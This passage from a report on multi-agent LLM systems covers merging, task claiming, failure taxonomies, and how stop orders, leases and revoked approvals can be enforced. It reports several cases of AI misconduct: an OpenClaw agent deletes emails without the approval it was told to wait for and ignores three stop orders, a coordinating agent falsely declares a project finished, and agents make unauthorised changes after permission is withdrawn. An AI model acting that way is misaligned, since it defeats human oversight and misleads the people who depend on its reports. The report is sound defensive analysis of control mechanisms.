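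Tests of both authors' requirements are better evidence. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave two agents separate requests for the same code. In competing tasks, both requests change the same passage, for example because one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants to reverse the order. One program can do both. In complementary tasks, the agents write parts that must work together. These are the percentages of tasks in which the final code met both requests:

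| Method | Competing, Claude Opus 4.8 | Competing, six open set-ups | Complementary, Claude Opus 4.8 | Complementary, six open set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git merges two separate versions | 14% | 9% | 54% | 44% |
| A model resolves the conflicts | 16% | 19% | 54% | 52% |
| The second agent continues from the first agent's code | 54% | 60% | 77% | 71% |
| One agent receives both requests | 62% | 60% | 86% | 72% |

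Git scored low on competing tasks partly because Mediratta and colleagues kept only tasks whose reference solutions Git could not merge. The model that resolved conflicts was an existing one built for that purpose, and a stronger model might do better. Still, the table suggests that writing code for both requests is easier than combining two finished versions. Often each version passed its own tests, but no combination of the two passed all the tests.

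When the second agent builds on the first agent's code, it may erase the first agent's work. Across both kinds of task, this happened in 15% of handovers, and in 30% when the second agent could also see the history of edits. The transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task.

Merging written instructions went much better. *One Skill Takes Over* (Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad, 2026) tested 16 pairs of instruction files for the same job, such as two sets of rules for describing a code change. Each file had six rules, and an output could satisfy ten distinct rules from each pair. Models that received both files usually followed one and ignored the rules found only in the other. When Claude Opus 5.5 merged each pair into a single file, seven different models followed 96–99% of the achievable rules. When the seven models merged the files themselves,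 they followed 71–95%.

The weaker models' mistakes included combining two independent rules into one and treating contradictory rules as compatible. Opus 5.5 correctly classified all 48 pairs of rules that affected each other, while the other models correctly classified between 2 and 39. A strong model can therefore preserve what two authors want if both have written it down as short, explicit rules. Razmara and colleagues also specified which author's rule should take precedence if two rules conflicted. Two pieces of code rarely come with such an instruction, and a reader has to infer much of the code's purpose.

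Some conflicting records cannot be combined into one. In Khan's example, one agent records that a project uses the database PostgreSQL, while another records that it uses DynamoDB. A merging program has to choose one or keep both and mark the conflict. In *StateFuse*, Volkov, Li and Luo (2026) built a shared memory that keeps both. It merges all recorded claims by union and shows contradictory ones side by side, so an agent can check before it acts.

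Keeping conflicting values, as StateFuse does, did not improve accuracy on 282 questions with conflicting facts. Every method scored 97.5%, including one that kept only the latest value, because the latest value was usually right. In a small simulation where agents could check a fact before acting, agents that saw the contradiction always succeeded, while those that saw only one value acted confidently on a wrong value in 40% of cases. A plain list of the conflicting values worked as well as StateFuse's more elaborate records.

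## How do large teams of agents cope in practice?

Most of the experiments so far used small teams on short tasks. Companies have run much larger teams for days or weeks, and four of their accounts describe what broke.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent splits a question among subagents that search the web in parallel. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the coding-tool company Cursor had agents write a web browser. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) set 1,000 agents to work on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

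| Project | Agents | How an agent gets a task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research system, June 2025 | A lead with 3–5 subagents, or more than 10 for complex questions | The lead assigns it | Scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on an internal test |
| Browser, January 2026 | Several hundred at once | Planners create tasks and workers pick them up | Over a million lines in about a week |
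| Compiler, February 2026 | 16 | The agent adds a file to a Git repository | 100,000 lines in two weeks, for just under $20,000 |
| Proof, November 2026 | One lead and 999 helpers | The lead divides the work, and agents claim tasks in a shared database | A complete proof in 28.7 hours |

### Who gets which task?

Cursor's first team of agents had no leader. The agents kept a task list in a shared file and had to lock the file before changing it. According to Lin, agents held locks too long, forgot to release them, crashed while holding them, or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. Lin's later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, gives the figure as one to three and adds that more detailed instructions did not help.

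If only one agent can hold a lock at a time, and each needs it for a fraction *s* of its working time, the team can never do the work of more than 1/*s* agents. A ceiling of two or three agents' work suggests that agents held the lock for a third to a half of their working time, far longer than it takes to update a list. Leases managed by ordinary software would have helped with the forgotten locks and the writes without a lock, because the software could have expired the locks and rejected the writes without relying on the model's memory.

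Cursor then switched to optimistic concurrency control. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents now chose small, safe changes and left the difficult work undone. Lin blames the lack of hierarchy, which left no agent responsible for the whole project.

The compiler team had no leader either, and its agents exchanged no messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file, named after the task, to the shared Git repository. Git refuses an upload from an agent whose copy is out of date, so if two agents tried to claim the same task, the slower one had to fetch the newer version first and would find the task taken. The agents therefore did not have to hold a lock while updating a list. However, each agent had to remove its file when it finished. Carlini describes no expiry time, so a crashed agent could have left its task claimed indefinitely.

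Having each agent claim a task worked as long as the tasks were separate. At first the agents had hundreds of failing tests to choose from. But when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one huge test, all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its share correctly. If not, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Different agents now found different bugs. Some errors still appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs required an additional method.

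The 1,000 agents in the proof project claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a Postgres database, whose transactions can handle many simultaneous writes. They did not use the special platform from Anthropic's earlier work on the theorem. The first attempts in that earlier work failed because agents lost track of the project's state. The platform fixed this by showing which statements still needed a proof and keeping each statement in its own file. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a team of dozens of agents using the platform produced 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days.

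Coordination mistakes do unusually little harm when a large team of agents works on a formal proof. The proof checker Lean accepts or rejects each proof, and an accepted proof stays valid whatever the other agents prove later. An agent with an outdated view of the project may duplicate work, but it can't invalidate a proved theorem. When agents build a browser, however, one agent's correct change can break another's.

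A leader that assigns all the work prevents agents from claiming the same task, but they can still duplicate work if the assignments are vague. In Anthropic's research system, the lead once asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated supply chains in 2025. The lead now has to give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on sources and clear limits. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so the instructions now state how many agents to use for each kind of question.

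### Waiting for the slowest worker

The lead agent in Anthropic's research system waits for a whole batch of subagents to finish before it continues, so one slow search can delay the whole batch. If each subagent independently has a 10% chance of being slow, a batch of five is late 41% of the time and a batch of twenty 88%. The lead also can't redirect a subagent that is already working. Anthropic accepted these limits in 2025 because an asynchronous design would make it harder to combine results, keep state consistent and stop errors from spreading.

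Cursor had the same problem after it gave its agents separate roles. In that version, a planner wrote the plan, an executor handed out tasks, workers did them, and a judge decided whether to run another round. According to the January account, separating planners from workers solved most of the coordination problems. According to the later one, the slowest worker held up the system, and a plan made entirely in advance could not adapt.

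Cursor next let one agent plan, delegate, review and merge. That agent slept at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished before it was. In the final design, planners only plan, and they can appoint sub-planners for parts of the project. Each worker changes its own copy of the code, then reports the result, any concerns and any departures from the task to its planner. The planner responds to each report as it arrives, without waiting for a whole batch.

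Quality checks created queues too. At one stage an "integrator" agent controlled what went into the shared code, and hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Cursor removed it and let workers resolve their own conflicts. Cursor also dropped a rule that every commit had to be error-free. Under that rule, one agent's typo could stop the whole team, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way.

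Without the two checks, the system reached about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin describes the remaining error rate as "small and constant" but gives no number, and recommends that an agent regularly clean up a separate copy of the code for release. Accepting some errors for speed makes sense for an experimental browser that Cursor never intended for outside users, but not for a payment system, where a temporary error can wrongly charge real customers.

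Carlini, by contrast, added automatic tests and stricter rules to block commits that damaged existing code, because new features often broke old ones late in the compiler project. Checks like these are more practical with 16 agents than with several hundred. He reports that fixes and new features still frequently broke something as the compiler neared the limits of the model's abilities.

### Shared machines, restarts and updates

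Agents that never touch the same file can still compete for memory, disk and processor time. Martin reports that a single shared machine reached its limit at about 100 agents. More than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because a resource ran out. In the 1,000-agent run, each agent had its own small virtual machine. Spare agents on the shared machine would not have helped, because they would have run out of the same resource.

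Cursor also ran each team on one large machine. After it limited memory use, the disk became the bottleneck because hundreds of agents were compiling the browser at once. A later run split the code into many self-contained parts. Agents then spent far less time waiting for compilation, and the team worked several times faster. Lin notes that Git and other programming tools use shared locks that hardly matter to a single user but slow down hundreds of agents. Source control also became the biggest bottleneck in Anthropic's own development work when daily merges grew more than tenfold, and the company moved to its own system.

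Long runs also need a way to continue after an error. The research system combines retries and regular checkpoints with the model's judgement. If a tool is failing, the software tells the agent, which can try another approach. Anthropic found that this "works surprisingly well", though it gives no success rate. It also advises having subagents save long results to files and pass the lead agent only a reference, so that the content does not change as agents retell it.

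An agent can crash itself. One of the compiler agents accidentally ran a command that killed every shell program in its container, including the loop that kept restarting it. This is a good reason to run such a loop somewhere the agent cannot reach.

Updating the software is another risk, because at any moment some agents will be halfway through a job they began with the old instructions and tools. Anthropic uses what it calls rainbow deployments, in which the old and new versions run side by side while traffic gradually moves to the new one, so agents that are already running can finish on the version they started with. Developers need to take a similar precaution when they change the workflow code in a durable execution engine.

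### What the MAST percentages count

The builders' accounts describe faults but give no counts. The most widely cited counts come from MAST, a classification of multi-agent failures that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that expert annotators first studied five frameworks on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. The full collection has 1,642 traces (records of runs) from seven frameworks. Meiklejohn writes in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (2026) that human experts annotated every trace, but *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) attributes the labels to a language model.

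Meiklejohn lists the share of each kind of failure. Added up by category, they come to:

| Category | Share of labels | Most frequent kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task (11.8%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Actions that don't match the agent's reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
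| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The 36.9% that Yang and colleagues cite for misalignment probably comes from an earlier version of the data.

The most common "inter-agent" failure in MAST is a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions, which can also happen when an agent works alone. The two labels that sound most like communication faults, withheld information (0.85%) and ignored input (1.9%), together make up less than 3%. That figure does not measure lost messages, because MAST's labels describe how agents behaved, and the same behaviour can have many causes. For example, *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring system for agent teams, links drifting off the task to invented facts and to several kinds of attack.

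In the shop example, suppose the first worker announces that it has renamed a function, and the second worker still uses the old name. Someone reading the conversation would probably label this as ignored input. Finding the actual cause takes more detailed records:

| What happened to the announcement | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The network lost it | A log of deliveries |
| It arrived after the second worker had written its code | The times of each delivery and each model call |
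| The software removed it while shortening the context | A copy of the exact text the model received |
| The model received it and ignored it | The same copy, with the announcement in it |

A stale read needs another record, showing which version of each file the agent had read. Resending the message would fix only the first of these four cases, so a team could easily choose the wrong remedy if it relied on the label.

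Some frequent labels may not mark a cause of failure. Repeating steps, for example, is often just part of exploring a problem. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* applied MAST to its own agents and found repeated steps in 71% of the successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 59% of the failed ones.

The labelling also introduces errors. Meiklejohn reports that MAST's model judge is 94% accurate compared with human experts. If this applies to each yes-or-no decision, a judge that makes 14 decisions per trace gets 0.84 of them wrong on average. These errors matter little for common labels, but they could outnumber the true cases of a rare one such as withheld information. In *MAESTRO*, three additional judge models saw only the final response and the correct answer, and judges sometimes disagreed about the kind of failure.

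The percentages may also not carry over to other kinds of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's systems share an orchestrator and a workspace. It argues that repeated steps, lost conversation history and restarted conversations, which make up 20.7% of MAST's labels, do not arise when each agent has its own context. This seems too strong for repeated steps, since an agent working alone can repeat itself. Still, a team with separate contexts could well have a different mix of failures.

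### Counting bugs in frameworks

Software bug reports come closer to identifying causes. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) started with 820 closed bug reports from LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents, examined 501 of them and kept 409. The researchers labelled each bug by its symptom, its root cause, the component that contained it and the conditions that triggered it. Unlike MAST's labels, these separate what a user sees from what went wrong.

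The study's findings are still limited because it includes only bugs that developers had fixed by August 2025, and only fixes to a framework's core. It took a random sample of 100 of LangChain's 419 reports so that one framework would not dominate, and only 17 bugs came from LangGraph. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses a wider range of sources, including forum posts and the history of public projects that use seven agent libraries. Both studies count each bug once, regardless of how many runs it affected.

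Such counts are especially likely to miss bugs that appear only after the model gives a particular response, because a user who repeats the run may get a different response and never see the bug again. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) studies these bugs using public reports from Codex, Gemini CLI, LangChain and CrewAI.

*MASLab* (2025) is one of the few papers to count how often a technical fault caused failures in actual runs. AgentVerse, a multi-agent system, requires the model to list the team members in a fixed format. With a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters, format errors caused 53% of the failures on one set of exam questions and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers chose this case because it was an outlier, and the model is old and small, so the figures are weak evidence about current teams. Still, someone who looked only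 at the scores could mistake a purely technical fault like this for poor reasoning.

### Why the natural fault rate is unknown

Calculating a natural fault rate requires both the number of faults and the number of opportunities for them. Cursor's account reports 10 million tool calls in a week, but not how many failed or had to run again. Of the four accounts, Martin's comes closest to a rate with "more than half" of the 100-agent runs, but it omits the number of runs and covers only exhausted machines. We found no public data set that gives both numbers for lost messages, crashes or stale reads in ordinary use.

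Builders also choose what to publish, and they have less reason to write about projects they abandoned. Anthropic wrote three of the four accounts and sells the models they describe, and Cursor sells a coding tool. Their descriptions of particular faults are still credible, since admitting that agents forgot their locks does not help sales, but most of the published faults are ones that somebody noticed and solved.

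Outsiders can check some of the finished work. The compiler's code is public, and Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who has built widely used compilers, likened it to "a competent textbook implementation". Its Git history also shows agents claiming tasks. Researchers could repeat the merges in such a history and count the conflicts, but the history doesn't record rejected claims or sessions that crashed before uploading.

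Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence too, because builders usually change several things at once. Cursor moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to OpenAI's models while it was redesigning its team of agents. The 1,000-agent proof used a third as many output tokens as the September proof and was a seventh as long, but its agents used a newer model and received 47 lemmas proved in the earlier work. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the shared database contributed.

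In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) compared agents that shared a directory with the same models working independently. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, a communicating team matched the success rate of four times as many independent agents. Independent agents sometimes did better when computing power was limited or progress was hard to measure. The comparison measures the overall effect of communication but does not separate its benefits from any faults it causes. To separate them, builders would have to log deliveries, file versions and restarts during ordinary work, and check a random sample of apparently successful runs for silent failures.

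Privacy makes such logging harder in commercial products. In the early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, engineers had to look inside an agent's container to find out what had gone wrong, but Anthropic says they often could not because the container also held the user's data.

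## What if the message that arrives late is an order to stop?

Queues, retries and automatic restarts keep unwanted work going as reliably as wanted work. Suppose the planner discovers that the payments agent is refunding the wrong customers and orders it to stop. Several mechanisms from earlier sections can defeat the order:

| Mechanism | Normal purpose | What can happen after the stop order |
|---|---|---|
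| Durable queue | Keeps tasks safe during a crash | The agent stops, and another agent takes the next refund from the queue |
| Sequence numbers | Keep messages in order | An earlier message is missing, so the software holds back the stop order |
| Supervisor | Restarts crashed agents | It mistakes the stopped agent for a crashed one and restarts it |
| Independent sub-agents | Survive a crash of the orchestrator | The orchestrator stops, but its sub-agents keep paying refunds |

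In *Prime Agent* (2026), a harness for teams of agents, sessions keep running after the program that started them disconnects, and messages wait until their recipient is active again. This helps when a laptop loses its connection, but it also means that closing the program doesn't stop the agents. Among ordinary coding agents, Claude and Gemini agents also leave background processes running, while Codex cleans them up, according to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026).

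In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw, software for personal agents, to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. The agent started deleting emails without waiting. Yue sent three orders to stop in the chat between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, but the agent kept running commands (Willison, 2026). She finally terminated it on its host computer, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Goldman (2026) reports that the set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that the software had to shorten the agent's context, which removed the instruction to wait.

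That explains the missing instruction but not the three ignored orders. The software may have delivered new messages only between turns, in which case an order to stop would wait until the work it was meant to interrupt had finished. An order sent through the chat also works only if the model obeys it, so a dependable stop control has to act on the harness or the machine.

### Recording the stop

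A stop order is safer as a lasting record than as a message alone:

1. The planner's software writes "job 17: stopped" to a database. The record stays outside the agents' checkpoints, so restoring an old checkpoint cannot erase it.
2. The software also sends the order to every running agent, so that they stop sooner.
3. The queue checks the record before handing out a task, the supervisor before restarting an agent, and the harness before every tool call.
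4. If the work should resume, somebody starts job 18. Job 17 stays stopped, so late copies of its tasks have no effect.

The record also helps if the stop order arrives before the task it should cancel. An agent that has never received the task might discard the order as meaningless and then carry out the task when it arrives. If the order has been recorded, the harness finds it before the first tool call.

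The extra lookups take little time compared with a model call. The main drawback is that every agent now depends on the database, and an agent that cannot reach it cannot check whether it should continue.

### Permission that runs out

A lease can limit how long an agent keeps working when a stop order arrives late. The agent may work only while it holds a lease, and the planner does not renew the lease of a stopped job. Suppose the lease lasts five minutes, and the harness renews it every minute and checks it before every action. If the network loses only the stop order, the agent learns of the stop at the next renewal, within about a minute. If the whole connection breaks, the agent can start new actions for at most five minutes. An agent that issues one 25-euro refund every ten seconds could issue about 30 refunds in that time, totaling 750 euros.

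The drawback of a lease is that a network fault also stops healthy agents. When a six-minute fault begins, they have between four and five minutes left on their leases, so they are idle for one to two minutes. A one-minute lease would limit the unwanted refunds to about 150 euros, but any fault longer than a minute would halt the whole team. The lease also limits only new actions, so a payment that starts in its last second may still finish after it expires.

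*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) limits permission by the number of protected actions instead of by time. A lease for ten refunds would cap the loss at 250 euros no matter how fast the agent worked. A slow agent could still use the permission weeks later, but the paper notes that a system can combine both limits.

Sub-agents can extend the delay. If an agent can give a sub-agent a new five-minute lease just before its own expires, a chain of three agents can keep working for almost 15 minutes. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) prevents this by requiring a sub-agent's permission to end no later than its parent's. It also requires each delegation to specify the longest acceptable delay before a withdrawal takes effect.

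*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes another method, in which sub-agents keep their credentials only while they receive regular proof that their parent is alive. This limits how long orphaned sub-agents can act, but it also stops healthy sub-agents when their parent merely crashes, unless a replacement takes over before their credentials expire.

### What supports the recommended controls?

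*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, discusses such orphans. It recommends that the orchestrator pass a shutdown order to its sub-agents, that every agent have a limited lifespan, and that the platform cap the number of agents and the resources they use.

There is little evidence for these controls. Reid and colleagues support passing down the shutdown order with only a 2023 paper on good practice, and they cite nothing for the other two controls. They cite measurements of some risks, such as agents leaking private information, but not of how often sub-agents keep running after their orchestrator stops. *AgentRM* (2026), a scheduler for agents, reports eliminating "zombie" agents in its own evaluation, which suggests that automatic clean-up is at least feasible.

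A lifespan limit needs little experimental support if software enforces it, but a badly set limit can let a sub-agent run past its parent's deadline. By default, *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models, gives a sub-agent half its parent's time limit. If the parent has 60 minutes and starts a sub-agent after 50, the sub-agent could run for up to 20 minutes past the parent's deadline if its limit is counted from its own start. Giving both agents the same end time avoids this.

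*EffGen* also allows five sub-agents at once by default. If a cap of five applies to each parent instead of the whole system, three generations can contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 sub-agents. The platform-wide cap that Reid and colleagues recommend would prevent this, but it only limits the damage and doesn't stop the agents.

An orchestrator can pass a shutdown order down to its sub-agents only if it is still running. It must also stop creating sub-agents before it lists the existing ones, or it may miss a new one. If it has crashed, another program needs a list of its descendants to stop them. *Prime Agent* keeps lasting identifiers for each session and its parent, which could be used to build that list.

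### What A2A and MCP promise

Neither of the two main protocols guarantees that work will stop. These are the rules in A2A, in Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) for ordinary calls, and in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* for long-running ones:

| | A2A task | Ordinary MCP call | MCP task |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the client cancel? | It sends a request with the task's ID | It closes the connection (over HTTP) or sends a notification (for a local server) | It sends a request with the task's ID |
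| What does it hear back? | The task's updated state, or an error | Nothing | An acknowledgement |
| Must the work stop? | No, the server only has to try | No, the server should stop but may ignore the order if it cannot cancel the call | No, the server decides whether and when |
| What if the connection breaks by accident? | The task continues | Over HTTP, the server must treat this as a cancellation | The task continues |

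A network fault can therefore cancel an MCP call that is still needed or leave an unwanted A2A task running. Repeating a cancellation is safe in A2A, so a client that receives no reply can send it again. An MCP client that never received a task's ID cannot cancel that task.

A refund may already have gone out by the time the order to cancel it arrives. Under MCP's rules for ordinary calls, the server should not send a response after a cancellation, and the planner should ignore one that arrives anyway, so the cancellation can suppress the only message confirming that the money has gone. The planner's software should check the payment with the bank before it reports that the refund was stopped, and start a compensation if necessary.

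*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) says that after deciding to withdraw permission, a system must still deal with every action it has already let through. It can let each action finish, block its remaining effects, or place it under another permission that is still valid. Letting the action finish may be best when an agent is halfway through editing a file, since an immediate halt could leave the file broken.

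Stopping agents across several companies is harder still. Reid and colleagues point to the circuit breakers that halt trading on stock exchanges as a model, but no standards body has brought agent platform operators together to build an equivalent. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other companies' agents.

### When an approval no longer holds

An agent's permission can go stale like any other information. Its context may still contain an approval that somebody has withdrawn or that the agent has already used, and checking the version of the data doesn't reveal this. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives the example of an owner who withdraws the only approval for a software release. The program and its destination have not changed, so a version check passes and the release goes ahead.

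Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code in which the product did something the user's approval did not cover. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, and the product did more than the user had approved. In the other five, something changed after the approval, but the product still treated the approval as valid. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved it. The advisories show that such flaws occur in widely used products, but not how often they cause harm.

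An experiment tested whether agents notice a withdrawn permission. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change:

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
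| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests.)

The test's design partly determines the figures without a signal, because in 22 of the 36 runs the agent could not have discovered the change. In the other 14, its ordinary tools could have revealed it, but GPT still made eight unauthorised changes and Sonnet nine. The status tool helped mainly GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. A notice worked much better if it arrived in time. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the agent had sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before any notice could reach it.

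Commit-time authorization, the remedy that Santos-Grueiro proposes, does not depend on a timely notice. The service that carries out an action checks the agent's authority in the same indivisible step. It needs at least one complete justification that meets all of these conditions:

- The approval is still valid and covers exactly this action.
- The facts on which the approval depended have not changed.
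- All required earlier steps are complete.
- The request matches what the owner approved.
- Nobody has cancelled this branch of the job.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but then withdraws the second approval. A faulty check might combine the still-valid first approval with the version number from the second. The change would then go through even though no valid approval covers version 8.

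With this protection, no unauthorised change took effect. The design guaranteed this, because the service applied the same rule that the experiment used for scoring. The agents' behaviour after a refusal is more informative. In a programming test, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system. When the service did not check for this, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published their code there in all 12 runs. With the check, they never did, and in 11 of 12 runs they published to a test system instead, as their instructions allowed. The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds.

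These experiments also support the Australian framework's recommendation to check permission again at every privileged action. Reid and colleagues cite only security guidance for this recommendation.

The protection covers only actions that pass through the checking service, and it is weaker when a different service manages the approvals. In that case, the approval service issues a reservation for one action, and the reservation stays valid until it expires, even if the owner withdraws the approval. If the reservation lasts five seconds and each service's clock may be off by 0.1 seconds, the action can take effect up to 5.2 seconds after the approval service issues the reservation.

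An agent may still have a permission after one approval for it is withdrawn. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of a company that withdraws a manager's authority after an agent has scheduled a data export. The export must not run if the agent's permission came only from that manager, but it may run if somebody else independently granted the same permission. The system therefore has to record who granted each permission, as well as what each agent may currently do. These records should be kept outside the agent's checkpoints, because restoring a checkpoint can bring back a withdrawn approval.

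### Stop or continue when contact is lost?

An agent that loses contact does not know whether it has missed a stop order. Let *p* be the probability that it has, *U* the harm from continuing unwanted work, and *H* the harm from halting wanted work. Stopping is better if *pU* > (1 − *p*)*H*. If agents miss a stop order in one of every hundred losses of contact, stopping is better only when continuing unwanted work is more than 99 times as harmful as halting wanted work.

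Stopping is usually safer for the payments agent. Suppose it could send out 25,000 euros in wrong refunds before anybody reached it, while a short pause would cost the shop about 50 euros in complaints. The agent should stop, because continuing could cost 500 times as much.

For an agent that controls a server room's cooling, continuing is safer. If it stops, the machines may overheat, while unneeded cooling only wastes some electricity. The agent should still do no more than necessary, for example by holding the temperature within a preset range and starting no other work.

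A rule that is safe for each agent may be unsafe for the team. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that shutting down all agents at once can cause dangerous disruption, and that agents left running after a partial shutdown may act unsafely without the others. In the shop example, a stop order might reach the checker but not the worker, which could then publish unchecked code. The planner can reduce this risk by stopping the worker first. If that order gets lost, the repository can still refuse any change that lacks a current approval from the checker.
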